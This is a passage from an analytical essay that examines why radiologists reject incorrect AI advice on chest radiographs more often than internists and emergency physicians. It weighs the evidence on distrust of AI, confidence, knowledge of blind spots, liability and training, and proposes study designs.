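Non-specialists have also acted on AI flags that were right. *Incidentally found resectable lung cancer with the usage of artificial intelligence* (Kwak, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 lung cancers that doctors at the Korean hospital had found by chance. In eight cases, a doctor from another specialty consulted a lung specialist before the radiologist's report arrived. One patient was a 77-year-old man admitted with gastritis. The AI gave his nodule a score of 50%, and the radiologist then reported no active lung disease,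 although the AI's result was attached to the film. Waiting for the radiologist's report could have delayed his diagnosis. Because the study included only confirmed cancers, it does not show how many patients had needless consultations or scans after a false alarm.

In *When the Diaphragm Deceives*, a case report, no radiologist read the film. The AI flagged fluid under the lung, and the treating team confirmed it with ultrasound. Participants in the online experiments could not check the AI's advice at the bedside.

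Emergency department records from before and after the introduction of AI are equally indirect evidence. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence Software for Limb Radiographic Fracture Recognition* covered 3,720 patients with limb X-rays. Discrepancies between readings fell by 17% after the software was introduced, but clinically relevant discrepancies hardly changed.

### The missing comparison

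These records include no comparison of how radiologists and other physicians respond to the same wrong AI output on the same chest films, though some hospitals have data that could be used to make one. *Assessment of a combined musculoskeletal and chest deep learning-based detection solution* used the records of 1,772 patients with reports from both an emergency doctor and a radiologist, and the two reports disagreed for 172 of them. But a hospital can't treat the radiologist's report as the correct answer in such a comparison, because the radiologist would then always be counted as right.

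In a suitable study, an emergency physician and a radiologist would read each film separately. Each would record a diagnosis, see the AI's output and then record a final diagnosis. The hospital would withhold the output for a random share of films, to show how often a second look alone changes a reading. Experts who had not seen the AI's output would decide the correct diagnosis, using CT where available, and would review agreements as well as disagreements. Repeating the measurement after a year would show whether either group had begun to check less.

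A large hospital could supply enough films for this comparison. Suppose emergency physicians abandon 30% of their right answers when the AI contradicts them, and radiologists abandon 20%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 290 readings in each group where the AI contradicts a right answer. If the AI is wrong on one film in ten and emergency physicians read 60% of those films correctly alone, they would need to read about 5,000 films, or somewhat more to allow for differences between individual physicians. The Korean hospital takes nearly 7,000 adult chest films a month. The main expense would be establishing the right answer for each film.

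## Which explanations for the difference have been tested

In the 2021 experiment, radiologists accepted wrong advice less often and right advice more often than internists and emergency physicians did. A good explanation has to account for both results. Greater scepticism, for example, would explain only the first, because it should also have led radiologists to reject more of the right advice.

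### Distrust of AI

Radiologists gave correct advice a quality rating 0.53 points higher, on a seven-point scale, when its label named a human radiologist than when it named an AI system. Among internists and emergency physicians, the difference was 0.22 points and not significant (p = 0.165). Gaube and colleagues concluded that only the radiologists showed algorithm aversion. They did not compare the two groups directly, but their standard errors allow it:

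difference between the groups = 0.53 − 0.22 = 0.31 points

standard error of the difference = √(0.15² + 0.16²) = 0.22 points

The p value is about 0.16 and the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.74, so the two groups may have been equally averse.

The radiologists' ratings also did not match their decisions. They rated wrong advice about one point lower than right advice and accepted it 41 percentage points less often. If acceptance followed ratings in that proportion, the AI label should have lowered radiologists' acceptance of right advice by about 20 percentage points, but the published coefficients imply that it had almost no effect. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the rating difference may have been too small to affect decisions, that the ratings may not have reflected real attitudes, or that radiologists may have given answers they thought others would approve of.

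Distrust of AI can't easily explain why radiologists were better than the other physicians at rejecting wrong advice, because their advantage was about the same whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. When the advice was wrong, the label changed the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.32 among radiologists and 0.31 among the other physicians. The margin of error is wide, though, and distrust could still have changed the advantage by up to about 14 percentage points.

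The 2023 experiment did not reproduce the aversion. Radiologists rated AI-labelled advice 0.02 points higher than human-labelled advice, and the other physicians rated it 0.04 points lower. Both groups also accepted slightly more of the advice when it carried the AI label. The increase was 3.15 points among radiologists and 4.22 among the other physicians, though neither increase was statistically significant on its own.

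Gaube and colleagues think the difference arose because the 2021 physicians saw some wrong advice and people forgive machines less readily than humans. They compared ratings of correct advice without arrows across the two experiments. The average rating rose from 4.96 in 2021 to 5.28 in 2023 for AI-labelled advice and stayed nearly the same for human-labelled advice (5.28 and 5.26). This fits their account, but they collected the second set of data two years later from different physicians, who may have had a better opinion of AI.

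If the account is right, aversion to the AI may result from skill at reading radiographs. A physician has to notice a mistake before holding it against the adviser, and radiologists probably noticed more mistakes. Because the films came in random order, the public data from 2021 could show whether physicians rated the AI lower after the first wrong suggestion they received.

In the 2023 experiment, the AI label raised radiologists' confidence in their diagnoses by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.06 among the other physicians. The published p value for radiologists is below 0.0001, but the analysis seems to treat each physician's six ratings as independent, although each physician saw only one label. After accounting for differences between physicians, the radiologists' increase is about 2.6 standard errors, and the difference between the two groups' increases is only about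 1.5. Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may assume an AI system reads films differently from a human, so its agreement seems like extra confirmation. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment could not show whether an AI label also makes radiologists more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

The expectation that experts discount algorithms comes partly from *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), by Logg, Minson and Moore, which Gaube and colleagues cite for the claim that algorithm appreciation fades among experts. The radiologists in the 2021 study showed no algorithm appreciation in their decisions, which is consistent with that claim. But if they had discounted algorithmic advice, they would have accepted correct advice less often than the other physicians, and they accepted it more often.

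### Attitudes, identity and years in practice

The 2021 team measured six characteristics of each physician: identification with the profession, belief in professional autonomy, attitude to AI, self-rated knowledge of AI, gender and years of practice. None significantly predicted which physicians were susceptible, but many physicians were classified as susceptible or not by chance.

Radiologists who identified more strongly with their profession made more accurate diagnoses (p = 0.042). The team measured identification with statements such as one about taking praise for doctors as a personal compliment. With six characteristics and two groups, at least one result this strong would occur by chance in nearly half of such studies. In 2023, identification had no association with accuracy (odds ratio 1.00).

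The 2023 experiment tests these explanations better because Gaube and colleagues put both groups into one regression. Radiologists still had 2.2 times the non-specialists' odds of accepting correct advice (95% interval 1.4 to 3.5) after controlling for identity, autonomy, attitude, AI knowledge and experience. The two groups had similar scores on everything except AI knowledge, where radiologists rated themselves higher.

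Time in practice can't explain the result either. The radiologists had more experience than the non-specialists in the 2021 study, but slightly less in the 2023 study (an average of 9.5 years against 10.8), and they still accepted more of the correct advice.

Some measures were rough. AI knowledge was a single self-rating from 1 to 5. The attitude score combined responses to three statements about whether AI will improve most people's lives, endanger society or threaten the physician's career. The score's reliability was 0.61, which would shrink any true correlation by about a fifth. Adjusting for a noisy measure in a regression removes only part of the effect of the characteristic being measured. Because the physicians in the 2023 study saw no wrong advice, the adjusted comparison applies only to the radiologists' greater acceptance of right advice.

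### Confidence

Radiologists may be better at sensing when a diagnosis is wrong. In the 2021 study, both radiologists and non-specialists reported less confidence in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. Gaube and colleagues took this as a sign that physicians often doubted wrong advice even as they followed it.

The team reported a t statistic for each group, 6.65 for radiologists and 8.43 for the other physicians. If these come from ordinary t tests over all the readings, confidence in right and wrong diagnoses differed by about 0.50 standard deviations among radiologists and 0.56 among the others. A randomly chosen right diagnosis would then have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 64% of the time for radiologists and 65% for the others, compared with 50% if confidence were unrelated to accuracy. Radiologists therefore seem to have been no better than the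 other physicians at recognizing when they were wrong.

Research on self-assessment explains how a physician can feel doubt and still accept the advice. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* distinguishes calibration from resolution. A well-calibrated physician who expects to be wrong 10% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Resolution is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a physician is typically 85% sure when she is right and 70% sure when she is wrong. Her confidence falls when it should, but at 70% she still considers the suggested diagnosis much more likely than any other, so she accepts it.

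In a 2026 study led by Eyal Bercovich of the University of Haifa and Rakefet Ackerman of the Technion, 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedic surgeons and paediatricians, judged whether bone X-rays showed a tumour or normal bone. On the difficult X-rays, participants were right about 37% of the time but still about 80% confident, according to a report on the Israeli news site ynet (גואטה, 2026, *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה*).

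Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, so the hard films misled the clinicians, who still felt confident. Nobody in the study received AI advice. A clinician who is 80% sure of a wrong reading would probably dismiss an AI system that contradicted it, which would be under-reliance. If the system made the same mistake, the clinician would have little reason to look again. The figures of 37% for accuracy and 80% for confidence combine radiologists with the other clinicians, so they do not show whose confidence was better justified.

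*Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* compared levels of training using skin images. It reports that medical students were less accurate than residents and qualified dermatologists but only slightly less confident, which made them the most overconfident group. Residents and qualified dermatologists did not differ significantly in accuracy. If internists reading chest films resemble these students, overconfidence could explain why they rejected a quarter of the correct advice in 2021, but not why they also accepted more wrong advice, since overconfident readers should reject that too.

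### Knowing where to look

Radiologists learn where abnormalities are easily missed, so they may catch a wrong suggestion by checking places that other physicians skip. Three of the eight shared films tested known pitfalls. One showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up through the diaphragm and sits behind the heart. Another showed a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung. The third showed a broken rib, with overlapping ribs that could be mistaken for a nodule.

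In the 2021 study, physicians were much more accurate with correct advice than with incorrect advice when diagnosing the hernia and the left pneumothorax. Gaube and colleagues suggested that over-reliance may be a particular risk where physicians do not know the blind spots. For the broken rib, accuracy was low with either kind of advice.

The 2022 experiment with boxes and example images allows a closer look, because it counted only the right diagnosis as correct. These are the results for both groups of physicians and both kinds of explanation together:

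| What the film showed | Wrong suggestion | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, right upper lung | Congested lung veins | 95% | 53% |
| Nothing abnormal | Pneumonia | 92% | 30% |
| Pneumothorax, right | Pneumonia | 97% | 26% |
| Dislocated joint between collarbone and breastbone | Thickened lung lining | 97% | 23% |
| Hiatus hernia, behind the heart | Nothing abnormal | 88% | 21% |
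| Pneumothorax, top of left lung | Pneumonia | 93% | 19% |
| Fluid in the lungs | Pneumonia | 94% | 19% |
| Broken rib | Nodule | 54% | 14% |

With wrong advice, physicians were right in 17.7% of readings of the three pitfall films and 29.4% of readings of the other five. This is weak evidence for the blind-spot account, because much of the difference comes from one of those five films, the upper-lung pneumonia. Without it, accuracy on the other four is 24.5%, and the remaining difference could be chance (p about 0.10).

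Physicians also did badly when the abnormality was not hidden. Fluid in the lungs usually affects large areas of the film, yet wrong advice was as damaging in that case as in the one with an abnormality at the top of the left lung. The wrong suggestion in the fluid case was pneumonia, which can look similar. How well a suggestion fits the visible shadows may therefore matter as much as where the abnormality is.

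The right pneumothorax is a useful comparison for the left one because the wrong suggestion for each film was pneumonia in the lower lung on the same side. Physicians made the correct diagnosis despite the wrong suggestion in 26% of readings of the right-sided film and 19% of readings of the left-sided one. The blind-spot explanation predicts a difference in this direction, but with fewer than 60 readings of each film, it could easily be due to chance.

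When the advice was right, boxes removed about half of physicians' errors on both the three pitfall films and the other five. They might have been expected to help most on the pitfall films, because they show physicians where to look. Accuracy did rise more on those films, from 71% to 86%, compared with 93% to 97% on the others, but physicians had made many more errors on them to begin with.

None of this shows whether knowledge of blind spots explains the difference between radiologists and other physicians. If it does, the radiologists' advantage under wrong advice should be largest on the pitfall films. Gaube and colleagues did not test that, and their sample was probably too small to show it. Only about 35 radiologists and 32 other physicians received wrong advice on each film. Even if the radiologists' advantage had been 20 points larger on the hernia and left pneumothorax films combined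 than on the remaining films, that difference would have been within the margin of error.

The arrows in the 2023 experiment provide an indirect test of whether internists and emergency physicians did worse than radiologists because they did not know where to look. If that was the reason, arrows should have narrowed the gap. They closed only about a fifth of the gap in acceptance of right advice, but the estimate is so imprecise that they may have closed most of it or none. In that experiment too, one film was much harder than the rest, and arrows appeared to help even the radiologists substantially on it.

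### When the advice arrives

In each experiment on the shared films, both groups received the advice at the same point, so its timing can't have caused the difference directly. The same timing could still have affected the groups differently. When a film and a suggestion appear together, a radiologist may look at the film first out of habit, while an internist may start with the suggestion. A record of what each physician opened first would show whether this happened.

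The order changed between the 2021 and 2022 experiments, but so did the scoring, so their results can't show what the order did.

Of the experiments described here, only the mammogram experiment from Milan compared rating images before seeing the AI's advice with seeing the advice first. Based on the rates in AuntMinnieEurope, rating first prevented about two misled readings out of 60 for the least experienced pair and one out of 60 for the most experienced. These numbers are too small to show whether the order matters more to less experienced readers, and no internists or emergency physicians took part. The Turkish experiment with general practitioners and emergency doctors recorded a first answer from everyone, so it could not compare the two orders.

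Gaube and colleagues suggest that showing advice only when a physician asks for it might reduce over-reliance, since people often discount advice when they have a choice. But a physician who is confidently wrong will not ask, so this could increase under-reliance. The team did not test the idea but called for research on it.

Hospitals have acted without waiting for a comparison of the two groups. הדר (2026), in *קודם תפענחו לבד, ואז תפנו ל-AI*, another ynet report, describes a new instruction to doctors to interpret the image alone before turning to AI. At the health conference it covers, senior figures warned that trainees' skills could erode and that doctors could come to rubber-stamp the AI's output. Reading first may help preserve those skills even if it does little to stop people changing their answers.

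### Fear of being sued

If a physician overrules an AI system and is wrong, a plaintiff's lawyer can use the record of that decision. Michael Bernstein, who also led the sham-AI experiment on chest films, tested how mock jurors react. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes two simulated malpractice cases based on CT scans, one in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed and one in which a radiologist missed a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the missed condition, jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time in the first case and 78.7% in the second, more often than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the system made errors.

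These results describe jurors' verdicts, not physicians' behavior. The evidence on physicians comes from Bernstein's earlier experiment, in which unneeded CT scans were slightly more common when the AI's results stayed on file. The participants in that experiment and the defendants in the mock trials were all radiologists, so neither study compares radiologists with internists or emergency physicians.

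Legal pressure also probably doesn't explain the radiologists' advantage. In both mock cases, a doctor was punished for ignoring a positive flag, which gives doctors a reason to accept flags, including false ones. Radiologists face a high risk of lawsuits, so if fear of liability affected the groups differently, it would probably make radiologists accept more wrong flags than other physicians. It is unlikely to have affected the 2021 results much, because the physicians answered an anonymous survey about patients they would never treat.

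### How much could reading skill explain?

The simplest explanation is that radiologists recognise more of what is on the film. A small model shows how far that alone could go. Suppose a physician either recognises the right diagnosis on a film or has no idea. If she recognises it, she accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. If she has no idea, she accepts whatever the adviser suggests with a fixed probability *g*. Let *k* be the share of films on which she recognises the diagnosis. Then

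acceptance of right advice = k + (1 − k) × g

acceptance of wrong advice = (1 − k) × g

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *k*, so in this model discrimination is the share of diagnoses a physician recognises. The 2021 rates would mean that radiologists recognised 41% of the diagnoses and the other physicians 13%. When they did not recognise the diagnosis, radiologists would have accepted 84% of suggestions and the others 72%.

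In this model, reading skill produces the whole difference in discrimination, and neither group has any special ability to judge advice. Radiologists even trust advice more than the other physicians do when they can't tell the answer themselves. The model is crude, because physicians often partly recognise a finding, but unaided readings could test it. If radiologists read far more than 41% of these films correctly alone, then wrong advice must have led them to abandon correct diagnoses they would otherwise have made.

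### Training, selection and daily practice

Even if reading skill explains the difference, the skill may not come from formal training. Doctors choose whether to apply to radiology and programmes select among the applicants, so people who are already good at reading images may be more likely to enter the specialty. Radiologists then read films every day for years, which might improve their reading even without five hours of teaching a week.

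AuntMinnie's *Radiologists less susceptible to visual illusions* reports an experiment by Radoslaw Wincza of Lancaster University and colleagues, in which experts in medical images judged illusions more accurately than a control group. The researchers believe that professional expertise may change perception beyond the expert's own field. But radiology training doesn't include illusions, and the same result would appear if people who resist illusions were more likely to become radiologists. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it tested people who were already experts.

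Comparing junior and senior radiologists partly controls for differences in who enters the specialty, since both groups have entered it. Very experienced radiologists were more resistant to wrong suggestions on mammograms, which suggests that they gained something after entering radiology that protects them. This could still be practice rather than teaching, and some weaker readers may have left the field or moved to other work over the years.

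No study described here assigned physicians to specialist training at random, and none could reasonably assign someone to four years of radiology. Several designs could come closer. Researchers could test new doctors just before they enter radiology or internal medicine, then test the same people at the end of residency. Subtracting the internists' change from the radiologists' change removes any stable difference that existed at the start. With invented numbers, suppose future radiologists accept 60% of wrong advice before residency and 45% after it, while future internists go from 64% to 58%:

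effect of radiology residency = (45 − 60) − (58 − 64) = −9 points

The groups differ by 13 points at the end, but they already differed by 4 points before training began. This design would still overestimate the effect of training if people who choose radiology would have improved faster anyway.

Where an examination rank decides who may enter radiology, researchers could compare doctors just above and just below the cut-off. The two groups should have nearly the same ability, and many of those just below would have chosen radiology if they could. Few doctors fall close to the cut-off in any one year, so such a study would have to combine data from several years.

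Researchers could separate the effects of teaching and daily practice by comparing radiologists who read chest films every day with radiologists who had the same residency but now read only breast or brain images. If daily practice matters most, the second group should have lost much of its advantage on chest films. Researchers could also make the opposite comparison, using emergency physicians who read many films a week but have had little formal teaching.

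A shorter course could be randomised, because United States rules leave emergency medicine programmes some freedom in how they teach image interpretation. A group of programmes could randomly assign residents to extra chest-film teaching, to practice on examples of an AI system's successes and failures, or to neither. The practice would resemble the introductory phase that Gaube and colleagues recommend for new users. All residents would then read some films alone and others with AI advice. If the film teaching improved both unaided accuracy and resistance to wrong advice, reading skill would probably explain the resistance. If the practice with AI examples improved resistance without improving unaided accuracy, residents would have learned something about judging advice itself.

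Such an experiment would not need to be large. Suppose film teaching lowered acceptance of wrong advice from 62% to 50%, and each resident saw ten wrong suggestions. If each physician's responses are as weakly correlated with one another as they were in 2021, about 55 residents in each group would be enough to detect the change reliably. But a few weeks of teaching is much less than a four-year radiology residency, so a course that had no effect would not rule out an effect of residency.
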